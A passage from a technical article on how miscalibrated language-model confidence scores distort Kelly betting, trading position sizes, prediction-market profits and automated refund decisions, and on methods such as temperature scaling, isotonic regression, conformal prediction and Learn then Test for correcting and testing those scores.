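Growth is highest where the derivative is zero, which means

$$\frac{p}{1+f} = \frac{1-p}{1-f}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f = 2p - 1$$

If $p$ is 0.5 or less, the best stake is zero. According to Ziemba (2016), the rule has the advantage of the highest long-run growth but the drawback of extremely large bets on favorable short-term opportunities.

Now suppose the score is 0.9 and the true chance of winning is 0.6. The gambler stakes 80% of their capital instead of 20%, and growth per bet is −0.29 instead of +0.02. After ten bets with six wins, 1,000 dollars has shrunk to 54, whereas the correct stake would have turned it into 1,223.

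The odds favor the gambler, and a stake of 0.8 has an expected profit of 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.4), or 16% of the gambler's capital. Averaged over all possible sequences of wins and losses, the capital therefore grows by 16% per bet, but a few very lucky sequences account for that average, and the typical gambler goes broke.

For small edges, *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) approximates the growth rate as $2a\delta - a^2/2$, where $0.5 + \delta$ is the true chance of winning and $a$ is the stake. Growth peaks at $a = 2\delta$ and falls to zero at $a = 4\delta$. Underestimating an edge is therefore much safer than overestimating it. A bettor who stakes half the optimal amount still gets three quarters of the maximum growth, while one who stakes double gets none and one who stakes more than double loses money.

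### Staking a fraction of Kelly

Many bettors stake only a fixed fraction of what the rule recommends. The table shows growth per bet for two exaggerated scores.

| Stake | Score 0.9, true chance 0.6 | Score 0.99, true chance 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Full Kelly | −0.291 | −1.385 |
| Half Kelly | −0.002 | −0.084 |
| Quarter Kelly | +0.020 | −0.006 |
| Correct stake | +0.020 | +0.005 |

Quarter Kelly completely fixes the first case but still loses money in the second. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) helps explain why. Staking a fraction $\lambda$ of Kelly is the same as staking the full amount on an adjusted probability,

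$$p' = \lambda p + (1-\lambda)\,p_m$$

where $p_m$ is the probability implied by the odds, or 0.5 for an even-money bet. With $\lambda$ at one quarter, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.60, which happens to be the true chance. A score of 0.99 becomes 0.62, and the stake is still more than twice what a true chance of 0.55 would justify.

The right fraction depends on how noisy the estimates are. *The Axiomatic Trader* (2026) derives it as $s^2/(s^2+\tau^2)$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the true edges across the available bets and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the estimation error. If the two are equal, the fraction is one half. The same shrinkage corrects the inflated top score in a ranked list.

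Staking only a fraction of the Kelly bet can't correct for scores that barely vary. If a model gives 0.97 or 0.98 to nearly every prediction, quarter Kelly stakes about 24% of the bettor's capital on every even-money bet. If only 51% of the predictions are right, the correct stake is 2%, and staking 24% loses about 2.5% of the bettor's capital per bet over many bets.

### Sizing positions in shares

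The label probabilities that Singh and Rezaeimanesh extracted from news about Nasdaq-100 companies had this problem. Fitting a temperature improved their calibration but did not change which predictions the gate selected. However, the researchers tested position sizes using stated confidence, the only score consistently available for all nine of their open-weight models. The results therefore show how position sizes respond to a change in scores, but not how well token probabilities would work for setting them.

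Each model read a company's headlines for the day, predicted UP or DOWN and stated a confidence from 0 to 100. The system held a position for five trading days, with a size of

$$\text{position} = \kappa \times \max(0,\; 2c - 1)$$

where $c$ is the confidence and $\kappa$ is a fixed scale. Singh and Rezaeimanesh chose $\kappa$ using 2021 returns so that the portfolio's annual volatility (the standard deviation of its returns) would be 5%. They also used 2021 data to fit a map from stated confidence to how often the predicted direction was right over five days. They then froze everything and tested it on 2022 and 2023.

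The scale and the map depend on each other. Suppose a model's confidence in a typical trade is 90%, so $2c-1$ is 0.8, and a scale of 0.05 produces a position of 4% of the portfolio. In the 2021 data, however, such trades were right only 55% of the time. Correcting the confidence to 55% lowers $2c-1$ to 0.1 and the position to 0.5%, so the designer raises the scale to 0.4 to restore the position to 4%. If someone later goes back to the raw confidence but leaves the scale at 0.4, the position jumps to 32%.

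Singh and Rezaeimanesh tested all four combinations. These are the average volatilities in 2022 and 2023, all from systems meant to run at 5%:

| | Scale fitted to raw confidence | Scale fitted to corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Raw confidence** | 9.8% | 11.8% |
| **Corrected confidence** | 3.3% | 8.4% |

Correcting the confidence without refitting the scale cut the risk by two thirds. Even the properly paired systems missed their target, presumably because markets in 2022 and 2023 differed from those in 2021. Qwen2.5-7B with raw confidence did worst, running at 2.3 to 2.8 times its intended risk.

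The researchers measured performance by certainty-equivalent return, which is the average annual return minus a penalty for variance. The Sharpe ratio in the table is return divided by volatility.

| System | Certainty-equivalent return | Sharpe ratio | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes, ignoring confidence | −0.8% | 0.05 | 9.0% |
| Raw confidence, own fixed scale | 2.7% | 0.44 | 8.8% |
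| Corrected confidence, own fixed scale | 12.0% | 1.64 | 7.8% |
| Raw confidence, adaptive scale | 6.6% | 1.42 | 4.9% |
| Corrected confidence, adaptive scale | 8.2% | 1.86 | 4.6% |

With fixed scales, correcting the confidence and refitting the scale added 9.2 percentage points a year. All nine models gained, by between 0.3 and 39.7 points, but only three of the gains were statistically significant. Without Qwen2.5-7B, which gained the most, the overall gain was 5.5 points.

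The adaptive systems adjusted their scale about once a month, lowering it if volatility had been above 5% and raising it if below. With this adjustment, the corrected confidence added only 1.6 points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.1). A team that monitors its realized risk may therefore get much of the benefit without labels.

There are other reasons not to read the 9.2 points as evidence that the models' confidence was informative:

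- The underlying predictions were weak. In the two models used for the ranking tests, next-day accuracy was between 50.3% and 51.8%, while always predicting the more common direction would have been right 53.8% of the time.
- Much of the gain appeared even with meaningless labels. The researchers refitted the map and scale 300 times after shuffling which predictions were right. The real labels did better than 299 of these refits, but by only 3.6 points on average, so the shuffled labels still gained about 5.6.
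- The gain was much smaller over a longer period. When the researchers refitted five of the models each year and tested them on the next, from 2022 to 2025, the average gain was 1.2 points and was not statistically significant.

The map also estimates how often a prediction is right, while the best position depends on the expected payoff relative to the risk. A trade that gains 1% when right and loses 2% when wrong loses money on average even if it is right 60% of the time. In 2025, the trades with the highest confidence no longer earned more than the others.

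### Calibrated forecasters that lose money

A bettor also needs to know more than the market does. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens, so a price of 0.30 implies a 30% chance. The Kelly stake on a contract with price $q$ is $(p-q)/(1-q)$ of the bettor's capital. Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, give the resulting growth at fair odds as

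$$g = D(p^* \,\|\, q) - D(p^* \,\|\, p)$$

where $p^*$ is the true probability and $D$ is the KL divergence. Capital grows only if the bettor's forecast is closer to the truth than the price is.

Suppose half of all events have a true chance of 0.9 and half have a true chance of 0.1, and the prices match these chances. A forecaster who always says 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, since half of the events happen. But when the price is 0.10, this forecaster stakes 44% of their capital on the event if they follow the Kelly rule. Ten such bets with one win turn $1,000 into about $25.

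This forecaster has no resolution, while the market has a lot. *Foresight Arena* (2026) shows that when prices are well calibrated, a forecaster's advantage in Brier score is roughly its resolution minus the market's resolution, minus its own miscalibration. It predicts a small advantage in heavily traded markets, around 0.01 to 0.03. Recalibration can remove the miscalibration term but cannot give the forecaster information the market lacks.

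Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, found the same gap between calibration and profit in forecasts by language models. As in most work on prediction markets, the models stated their probabilities. These are four of the models, each with whichever of three staking rules suited it best:

| Model | ECE | Return on money staked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.011 | +17.5% |
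| GPT-5.2 | 0.013 | −4.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.069 | −4.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.100 | −5.4% |

GPT-5.2 was almost as well calibrated as Claude Opus 4.6 but lost about as much as DeepSeek R1, whose ECE was nearly eight times higher. One reason is that a forecast close to the market price improves a model's calibration but leads to little or no betting. Most of GPT-5.2's forecasts were within 0.15 of the price. In its group of seven models, the share of winning bets fell from over 50% to below 30% as the gap between forecast and price approached 0.5, so a rule that bets more when the gap is larger would stake the most where these models were least reliable.

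### Profit without the Kelly rule

Gu and colleagues propose staking rules that turn greater accuracy into an expected profit. The simplest is to buy a number of contracts proportional to $p - q$, or to bet against the event if this is negative. A contract bought at price $q$ has an expected profit of $p^* - q$, so the total expected profit is

$$(p-q)(p^*-q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(q-p^*)^2 - (p-p^*)^2 + (p-q)^2\right]$$

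The first term in the brackets is the market's squared error, the second is the forecaster's, and the third is their disagreement. If the forecaster is more accurate than the market, the expected profit is positive, before fees and any effect of the purchase on the price. Because of the third term, a less accurate forecaster can sometimes profit too. For example, with a forecast of 0.9, a price of 0.5 and a true chance of 0.6, the expected profit is 0.04.

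Those are the numbers from the first Kelly example, where the logarithm of the gambler's capital fell by 0.29 per bet. Both results are correct, because that gambler still had a positive expected profit. Gu and colleagues' guarantee covers expected profit, so a bettor using their rule must still keep the total stake small enough to survive a run of losses.

The choice of stake can even change which forecaster does better. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compares the forecast of 0.9 with one of 0.45 at the same price and true chance. The 0.45 forecast has the better Brier score, but it is on the wrong side of the price and loses money at any stake. With equal stakes, the 0.9 forecaster does better. Under the Kelly rule, both lose, but the 0.45 forecaster loses far less (0.025 per bet, against 0.291) because the stake is only 10%.

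Gu and colleagues tested their rules on 94,453 forecasts by 18 models. In simulations where purchases did not move the price, betting in proportion to the gap returned 38.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro with one of its prompts and 29.0% for Claude Fable 5. The Kelly rule lost the entire bankroll for both models.

Some of that collapse may be due to the paper's formula. The paper gives the Kelly stake as $|p-q|/(1-q)$ whichever side the bettor takes, but the correct stake against an event is $(q-p)/q$. At a price $q$ of 0.95 and a forecast $p$ of 0.85, the paper's formula gives a stake of 200% of the bankroll, which requires borrowing, when the correct figure is 10.5%. Exaggerated forecasts are still dangerous under the correct rule, but the paper's comparison probably overstates the danger.

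The researchers, one of whom works for the prediction market Kalshi, also ran a live test there with 200 dollars. After 26 days the account held 361 dollars, a return of 80%. Leaving out the three best and three worst trades reduced the return to 24%, so a few trades produced most of the profit.

### Between the forecast and the trade

In *Beyond Forecasting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much the rules for turning forecasts into trades matter. They replayed archived decisions from their own trading agent with the same forecasts and prices, changing only which trades the agent made and how much it staked.

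| Policy | Trades | Return on stake |
|---|---|---|
| 10 dollars on every forecast with a positive edge | 58 | −10.7% |
| The same trades and total stake, in proportion to the edge | 58 | −55.5% |
| 10 dollars on edges above 5 percentage points | 48 | −9.3% |
| 10 dollars on trades that pass all filters | 42 | −4.7% |
| Quarter Kelly on trades that pass all filters, with limits | 42 | +15.9% |

Staking more when the agent's forecast was further from the market price multiplied the loss by five. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 0.5, so a large gap was often a sign of a large error. For one contract, the market price implied a 34.6% chance that oil would stay below $100, while the agent's forecast was 82%. Full Kelly would have staked 72.5% of the bankroll on that contract, and quarter Kelly 18.1%.

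The positive result for the complete system rests on only 42 trades. Its 95% interval, 3.8% to 30.0%, was calculated as if the trades were independent, but several contracts can depend on the same event. When 90 trades from an earlier version of the agent were added, the return with fixed stakes was 5.9%, and its interval included zero.

Large stakes are more dangerous when several bets can fail for the same reason. Suppose a bettor places five even-money bets at once, each with a true 60% chance of winning and a stake of 20% of the bettor's money. If all five depend on the same fact, the bettor has a 40% chance of losing everything. Using several models may not help much. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) simulated markets with ten language-model traders and found that the traders were all right or all wrong more often than they would have been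 if their errors were independent.

Wang and colleagues enforce their limits on stakes, total exposure and losses in ordinary code, because models often fail to follow limits that appear only in a prompt. Code also guards against simple arithmetic errors. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models that set their own stakes slightly exceeded their budget in three runs.

Limiting stakes does not make a losing forecaster profitable. In *JockeyBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026), 29 models forecast 324 Japanese horse races without seeing the odds, mostly by writing prediction programs. A separate rule then placed Kelly bets of at most 1% of the bankroll. Every model lost money on average, with returns from −3.2% to −67.5%. Bets of equal size also lost money, so sizing was not the only cause. The racetrack keeps about 20% of the money bet, which a forecaster has to overcome to make a profit.

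The Kelly rule also selected the wrong races. It bets only when the forecast is high relative to the odds, which tends to happen when the forecast is too high. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash forecast each race directly, it gave its top picks an average chance of 17.9%, and 22.1% of them won, so a calibration check on all the races would have suggested that the model was too cautious. The picks the rule bet on had an average forecast of 17.5%, but only 7.2% of them won.

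### Dividing hours and samples

The support desk faces the same problem when it uses scores to divide reviewers' time among queues. The first hours spent on a queue usually catch the most wrong payments, so the best split depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. If every hour caught as many wrong payments as the one before, the desk should put all its hours into the queue with the highest error rate, and only the order would matter.

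Suppose three queues contain 50%, 30% and 20% of the wrong payments, and each doubling of the hours spent on a queue brings a benefit proportional to that queue's share. The desk must then maximize $\sum_i p_i \ln h_i$, where $p_i$ is the queue's share of the wrong payments and $h_i$ is its hours. This is the same as Kelly's problem when a gambler divides all their capital among the possible outcomes of one event. The solution is to divide the hours in proportion to $p_i$.

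| Division of 100 hours | Hours per queue | Equivalent hours, if divided ideally |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate scores | 50, 30, 20 | 100 |
| Equal shares | 33, 33, 33 | 93 |
| Exaggerated scores | 90, 8, 2 | 57 |

Dividing the time in proportion to the exaggerated scores wastes the equivalent of 43 hours, even though the scores put the queues in the right order. Dividing it equally would waste only 7.

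*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026) applies similar reasoning to robotics, weighting test trials by a Kelly-style rule. It shows that these weights nearly minimize the error of the estimated performance. The rule needs an estimate of each trial's variance, and overconfidence in that estimate can be particularly harmful.

Suppose the desk can audit 1,000 automatic payments to estimate the overall accuracy of two equally large groups. The standard method samples each group in proportion to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the group's accuracy, because accuracy near 0 or 1 takes fewer samples to estimate. The model's average score is 0.99 for the first group and 0.80 for the second, but the true accuracies are 0.70 and 0.80. If the desk uses the scores as $p$, it audits 199 payments from the first group and 801 from the second. With the true accuracies, it would audit 534 and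 466. Using the scores makes the variance of the estimate 70% higher than under this optimal split, while an equal split would raise it by less than 1%. The desk also audits fewer payments from the group where the model is overconfident, which makes the overconfidence harder to find.

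## How can the scores be corrected and tested before use?

Each payment the desk audits gives it another ticket with a known outcome, which it can use to correct its scores. It should reserve some of these tickets for testing, because a correction nearly always looks good on the cases used to fit it. Correction methods differ in how many labelled cases they need and which errors they leave uncorrected.

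### Temperature and Platt scaling

Let $L$ be the log-odds of "refund due" for a ticket. Temperature scaling divides it by one number:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-L/T)}$$

The engineer chooses the $T$ that minimizes the average of $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the corrected probability of what happened. A few hundred labelled cases are often enough to estimate $T$ because it is a single number. Values of $T$ above 1 correct overconfidence, and values below 1 correct underconfidence. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, a temperature of 0.40 cut one underconfident model's ECE from 0.232 to 0.022 on English voice-assistant requests.

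Temperature scaling cannot correct a bias towards one label. A ticket with log-odds of 0 stays at 0.5 at any $T$, even if only 30% of such tickets call for a refund. The method also fails when the software has already rounded a score to 0 or 1. Jev, a commercial decision model, returns scores to two decimal places, and about three quarters of its answers put exactly 1.00 on one option. Those answers have infinite log-odds, so dividing by $T$ changes nothing.

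Platt scaling adds an offset, which corrects the lean:

$$L' = aL + b$$

The engineer fits $a$ and $b$ the same way as the temperature. Estienne and colleagues use a version for any number of labels, $\tilde q = \mathrm{softmax}(\alpha \log q + \beta)$, where $q$ holds the label probabilities and $\beta$ holds one offset per label. They tested it with Llama 3.2 1B on five text classification tasks. On four of them, the raw probabilities had a higher cross-entropy than assigning the overall label frequencies to every text, even though the model's choices were better than chance. Temperature scaling often helped little, while adding the offsets worked significantly better.

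With two labels and a positive $a$, Platt scaling keeps the tickets in the same order. It also assumes that the correct log-odds are a linear function of the raw log-odds, so it cannot fit scores that are accurate in the middle of the range and too extreme only at the top.

### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression, which averages neighboring groups wherever the refund rate falls as the score rises, can follow any curve that never falls. It looks for the non-decreasing function $\psi$ that minimizes

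$$\sum_i \bigl(\psi(s_i) - y_i\bigr)^2$$

where $s_i$ is the raw score and $y_i$ is 1 if a refund was due and 0 otherwise.

This flexibility requires more labelled cases, because each step of the curve is estimated only from the cases within it. The estimates are least reliable at the ends of the curve. For example, if the 12 highest-scoring tickets all called for a refund, the corrected score there would be 1.0, even though a true frequency of 0.8 would produce 12 out of 12 about 7% of the time.

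### Subtracting the prompt's lean

Contextual calibration subtracts the lean that the prompt shows on an empty input such as "N/A", whose log-odds are $L_0$, and needs no labelled cases:

$$L' = L - L_0$$

Batch calibration instead computes $L_0$ from the average label probabilities over a batch of real tickets. This average reflects the model's lean on realistic messages, but also how common refunds are. If 80% of the tickets call for a refund, an accurate model's average is 0.8, and subtracting the resulting $L_0$ turns a correct score of 0.8 into 0.5.

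Estienne and colleagues point out that methods of this kind implicitly assume that all labels are equally common, which is roughly true of many research datasets. A desk that knows its overall refund rate can avoid this assumption by choosing the offset that makes the average corrected score equal to that rate. Neither version corrects overconfidence or a bias that varies from ticket to ticket.

### Borrowing a base model's calibration

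Base models are often well calibrated on exam questions, so a team without labelled cases might use the base model to correct the tuned model's probabilities. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (2023) proposed choosing the temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities closest to the base model's, as measured by KL divergence.

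Fitting the tuned model's temperature to match the base model can overcorrect when the two models rank different answers first. Suppose there are two answers, A and B, and the base model gives A a probability of 0.3, while the tuned model gives A a higher probability than B. Raising the temperature moves the tuned model's probability for A toward 0.5 but never below it, so the closest match to 0.3 is at an infinite temperature. A few such cases can make the fitted temperature much too high.

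Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, therefore fit the temperature only on questions where both models choose the same answer:

$$\min_T \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{agree}} D\bigl(p_i^{\text{base}} \,\|\, p_i^{\text{tuned}}(T)\bigr)$$

On the MMLU exam questions, this cut the ECE of the tuned Gemma 3 12B from 23.7% to 8.6%. A temperature fitted to the correct answers cut it to 9.7%, but was fitted on only a small validation set for each subject. The base model can come from a different company than the tuned model. Using Gemma 3 12B as the base, Luo and colleagues lowered GPT-4o's ECE on medical exam questions from 21.2% to 7.0%.

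The method depends on the base model being calibrated for the task. On the census records, base models gave nearly everyone a score close to 0.5, and a tuned model matched to them would have the same error. Agreement between the models is also evidence that an answer is right. If the base model gives an answer a probability of 0.7 and the tuned model chooses it too, the answer is probably right more than 70% of the time. The corrected scores may therefore be too low where the models agree and too high where they disagree. *SupportCal* (2026) puts the disagreements back into the fit but gives less weight to those where the base model assigns little probability to the tuned model's answer.

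Luo and colleagues also report higher accuracy among answers above every fixed cut-off they tried. Most of that gain probably comes from fewer answers passing the cut-off, since scaling with a single temperature changes the ranking of answers very little.

### One ticket through each correction

Suppose the double-charge ticket now has only two possible labels, "refund due" and "no refund due", and its raw log-odds are 3.0. The table shows what each method would do to this score, using invented but plausible fits.

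| Correction | Calculation | Probability | Labelled cases needed | Error it cannot fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 0.953 | None | |
| Temperature of 2 | 3.0 / 2 = 1.5 | 0.818 | Few | A lean towards one label |
| Platt scaling | 0.5 × 3.0 − 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.731 | Few | A curved relationship |
| Isotonic regression | 60 refunds among 80 tickets in the same step | 0.750 | Many | Ties and thin data at the ends |
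| Prompt's lean (0.62 on "N/A") | 3.0 − 0.49 = 2.51 | 0.925 | None | Overconfidence |
| Temperature of 1.8 from a base model | 3.0 / 1.8 = 1.67 | 0.841 | None | The base model's own errors |

A wrong refund costs the desk nine times as much as a missed one, so the software pays only if the probability that a refund is due is above 0.9. If a missed refund costs 1 unit, the raw score gives an expected cost of 0.047 × 9 = 0.42 for paying and 0.95 for not paying, so the software pays. After Platt scaling, the expected cost is 0.269 × 9 = 2.42 for paying and 0.73 for not paying, so the software does not pay. If the only correction had been to subtract the prompt's bias toward one answer, the software would still have paid.

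The desk could get the same decisions by moving its cut-off to a raw score of 0.9955, since solving $0.5L - 0.5 = \ln 9$ gives $L = 5.39$. No method in the table makes the model better at telling these tickets apart.

### Training the model on the same cases

Developers can also use labelled cases to fine-tune the model. Estienne and colleagues did this with between 32 and 2,464 examples, depending on the task. The fine-tuned model made far fewer errors than the original model with corrected scores, but it was overconfident on new texts.

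Fitting a correction on the same examples does not help, because the model is already well calibrated on the texts it has learned from. Setting some aside leaves fewer for training. Their solution takes four steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on 70% of the examples.
2. Fit the correction on the other 30%.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy on all the examples.
4. Apply the correction from step 2 to that copy.

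This assumes the two copies are overconfident to a similar degree. Combining fine-tuning with correction matched or beat either method alone on both error rate and cross-entropy. It also brought the 1-billion-parameter Llama model close to Qwen2.5-7B.

### Typed decision models

A typed decision model takes a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option without generating text. TypeSafe AI announced the first such model, Jev, on 15 September 2026, according to *Beyond Calibration* (2026). *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) lists six later ones, most with open weights.

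In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) compared Jev with two ordinary chat models on 37 datasets. For the chat models, they gave each option a one-token code, turned reasoning off and rescaled the token probabilities. Averaged over 33 datasets, the ECE was 0.074 for Jev, 0.075 for Qwen3.8-27B and 0.184 for the smaller Gemma-4-E4B. Jev chose the right option more often than Qwen on most datasets, but the rescaled token probabilities from Qwen, an open model, were about as well calibrated.

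When a request asked about many rare labels at once, Jev's probabilities were much too high. It gave "yes" an average probability of 20.9%, but only 4.1% of the labels applied. Deußer and colleagues fitted new cut-offs on 1,000 labelled examples, which raised F1 from 0.50 to 0.75 for unfair contract terms. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of true cases that are flagged. For void clauses in German contracts, F1 stayed at 0.20 because the scores separated void from valid clauses too poorly for any cut-off to help.

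The developers of Jev and its open-weight rival Laya both say calibration is a goal of their training, which resembles the use of calibration rewards for reasoning models. *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (2026) sensibly requires that such training still show a benefit when compared with a model that has had temperature scaling.

Good calibration on one task is also weak evidence of good calibration on another. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Jev's expected calibration error was 0.020 on Portuguese voice-assistant requests, 0.076 on news headlines, 0.162 on political claims and 0.171 on financial tweets.

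### A small classifier as the alternative

Laya has a version with 322 million parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary processor in about 12 milliseconds per decision. Fine-tuning this version on labelled examples is similar to training a small supervised classifier. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* measures how many examples the fine-tuned model needs to come within 2 percentage points of Jev's accuracy.

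| Task | Labelled examples needed | Accuracy of the fine-tuned model, largest training set |
|---|---|---|
| Financial tweets | 250 | 92.6% |
| Fake or real news in Portuguese | 250 | 98.1% |
| Voice-assistant requests in Portuguese | 4,000 | 96.0% |
| News headlines | 8,000 | 83.1% |
| Ratings of political claims | Not reached with 8,000 | 32.4% |

Jev was right on only 72.8% of the financial tweets. A desk with a few hundred labelled tickets should therefore try a small classifier before using the tickets to correct a large model's scores. After temperature scaling, the small models were also better calibrated than Jev on the four tasks other than voice-assistant requests, although Jev's scores were uncorrected.

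High accuracy can depend on incidental features of the training data. Removing the punctuation from the Portuguese news articles lowered the fine-tuned model's accuracy by 34 percentage points, because punctuation differs between the fake and real articles in that dataset. A test set from the same source would not have revealed this reliance on punctuation.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

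Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of a corrected probability. Suppose the desk has 99 closed tickets and wants its sets to contain the right label 90% of the time. For each ticket, the software calculates 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right label, then takes the 90th smallest of these values. If that value is 0.85, the set for a new ticket includes every label with a probability of at least 0.15. The double-charge ticket, with its original probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, gets the set {A, B}, and the software sends it to staff.

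The guarantee follows from counting. If the new ticket comes from the same source as the other 99, its value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It is therefore among the first 90 at least 90% of the time. In general, the software uses the value in place $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ among $n$ closed tickets, and

$$P(\text{right label in set}) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

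The 90% guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, but only as an average over all tickets. If 80% of tickets are easy and their sets contain the right label 96% of the time, the sets for the hard 20% can contain it only 66% of the time and the average is still 90%. If the share of hard tickets then rises to half, new tickets no longer resemble the closed ones, so the guarantee no longer applies and coverage falls to 81%.

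The guarantee also does not apply separately to the tickets the desk would handle automatically. Suppose 600 of 1,000 tickets get a single label and are handled automatically, while the other 400 get all three labels. A set with all three labels always includes the right one, so all 100 errors that the guarantee allows can fall among the 600, and about 17% of the automatic decisions would be wrong.

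Sets can meet the guarantee and still be too large to be of much use. For the political claims in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, sets with a 90% target contained the right rating 89% to 91% of the time, but they included about four of the six possible ratings.

### Choosing a cut-off that keeps a promise

Anyone running a system that acts automatically needs to know how often its accepted decisions are right. Choosing the lowest cut-off at which, say, 95% of the accepted labelled cases were right is unreliable, because the observed accuracy at that point is about as likely to be too high as too low. In the main tests in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, this method missed its target in 39% to 53% of trials whenever the target was hard enough to matter.

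An existing method called Learn then Test requires stronger evidence. It starts at the highest cut-off with enough cases and moves down. At each one, with $n$ accepted cases of which $c$ were right, it calculates how likely a system with a true accuracy of exactly $\alpha$ would be to do at least that well:

$$P\bigl(\mathrm{Bin}(n, \alpha) \geq c\bigr) \leq 0.05$$

It stops at the first cut-off that fails this test and keeps the previous one. For a target of 95% and 200 accepted cases, at least 196 must be right, compared with 190 under the obvious method. Even with no errors, the desk needs 59 accepted cases to support a target of 95% and 299 to support a target of 99%.

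In 147 of 190 evaluations where the labelled and new cases came from the same source, the obvious method missed its target more than 5% of the time. Learn then Test stayed within 5% in all 190. But its guarantee, like that of conformal prediction, requires the labelled and new cases to come from the same source. On fresh requests, one model's overall accuracy was one percentage point lower, and it missed its 99% target in 30% of trials.

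Language has a larger effect. Jev's ECE stayed between 0.009 and 0.030 in every language version of the requests, but a cut-off chosen in English met the 95% accuracy target for accepted answers in only 8 of the 51 other versions. Accepted answers in English were right 96.2% of the time, so a drop of more than 1.2 percentage points meant missing the target.

### How ECE misleads

Errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin. Suppose half the cases in a bin score 0.6 and are positive 80% of the time, and the other half score 0.9 and are positive 70% of the time. The average score and the frequency of positives are both 0.75, so the bin adds nothing to the expected calibration error (ECE). Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that researchers rarely justify their choice of bins.

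Small samples, by contrast, inflate the ECE. With 200 cases spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated score has an ECE of about 0.07 from chance alone. With 20,000 cases, the figure is about 0.007. *TypedBench* (2026) therefore compares each model's ECE with the value a calibrated model would get on a sample of the same size.

When positive cases are rare, the expected calibration error (ECE) can be low even if the scores that trigger action are badly calibrated. Suppose 980 of 1,000 payments have an accurate fraud score of 0.01. The other 20 score 0.90 and are blocked, but only half of them are fraudulent. The ECE is just 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.008, because the bin with the 0.40 error holds only 2% of the payments.

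A constant score can have an ECE of zero, as it did on the ten refund tickets. *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) therefore also measured the value of acting on a score. Llama 3.2 3B wrote commands for other software, and the probability of each command was used as its score. Running a right command earned 1 point and running a wrong one lost 9, so the cut-off for running a command was 0.9. Acting on the raw scores lost an average of 1.53 points per case. Replacing each score with the observed accuracy in its bin cut the calibration error from 0.312 to 0.036. This prevented the losses, but the average gain was zero, the same as never running a command.

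### A test before deployment

The desk should draw its labelled tickets from recent traffic and keep the typing errors, mixed languages and missing details. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, adding typing noise to the requests lowered Jev's accuracy by only about one percentage point, but a cut-off chosen on clean text then missed its 95% target in 15% of Portuguese trials and 75% of English trials.

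The desk can use half of the tickets to fit the correction and the cut-off, and the other half to calculate the realized cost. Suppose that on 1,000 test tickets the software pays 300 refunds, 24 of them wrongly, and misses 250 that were due. The cost is 24 × 9 + 250 = 466. Never paying automatically would miss all 526 refunds that were due and cost 526, so the software saves 60. With 40 wrong payments, the cost would be 610, and the desk would do better to turn automatic payments off.

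The 24 errors are themselves uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 15 to 33, and the software stops saving money at 30. To find out whether tickets that score around 0.90 really call for a refund 90% of the time, give or take 3 percentage points, the desk needs

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{0.03^2} \approx 385$$

labelled tickets in that bin alone. If 8% of tickets fall in the bin, a random sample would have to contain about 4,800. It is much cheaper to pick tickets with scores near the cut-off and label those.

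The desk should repeat the calculation for each language, product and customer group that it can identify. One version of Laya had an ECE of 0.045 on all Portuguese requests but 0.312 on those about dates and times. Chance inflates the ECE in small groups, so each group needs enough cases.

The test should also include repeated runs. Jev made the same decision in all three runs on 99.3% of requests, though about 5% of its probabilities moved by more than 0.01. But repeating an identical prompt is not enough. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) found that reordering the options lost many more correct decisions than repeating the same order, and that reordering did not reveal errors the model made in every order. The desk should also vary the wording and, if the model checks earlier answers, test it with those answers both inside and outside the user's turn.

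Any change to the model, the prompt or the code that reads the score calls for a new fit. If the score sets amounts of money, the stake scale needs refitting too. Versions 1.13 and 1.14 of Jev disagreed on 1.4% of the Portuguese requests and 0.9% of the English ones. Differences this small can matter, because the English cut-off in the language test had a margin of only 1.2 percentage points.

Once the system is running, staff should label a random sample of the decisions it makes without review. The tickets they already review mostly have low scores, so the outcomes of those tickets are weak evidence about the payments that nobody checks.
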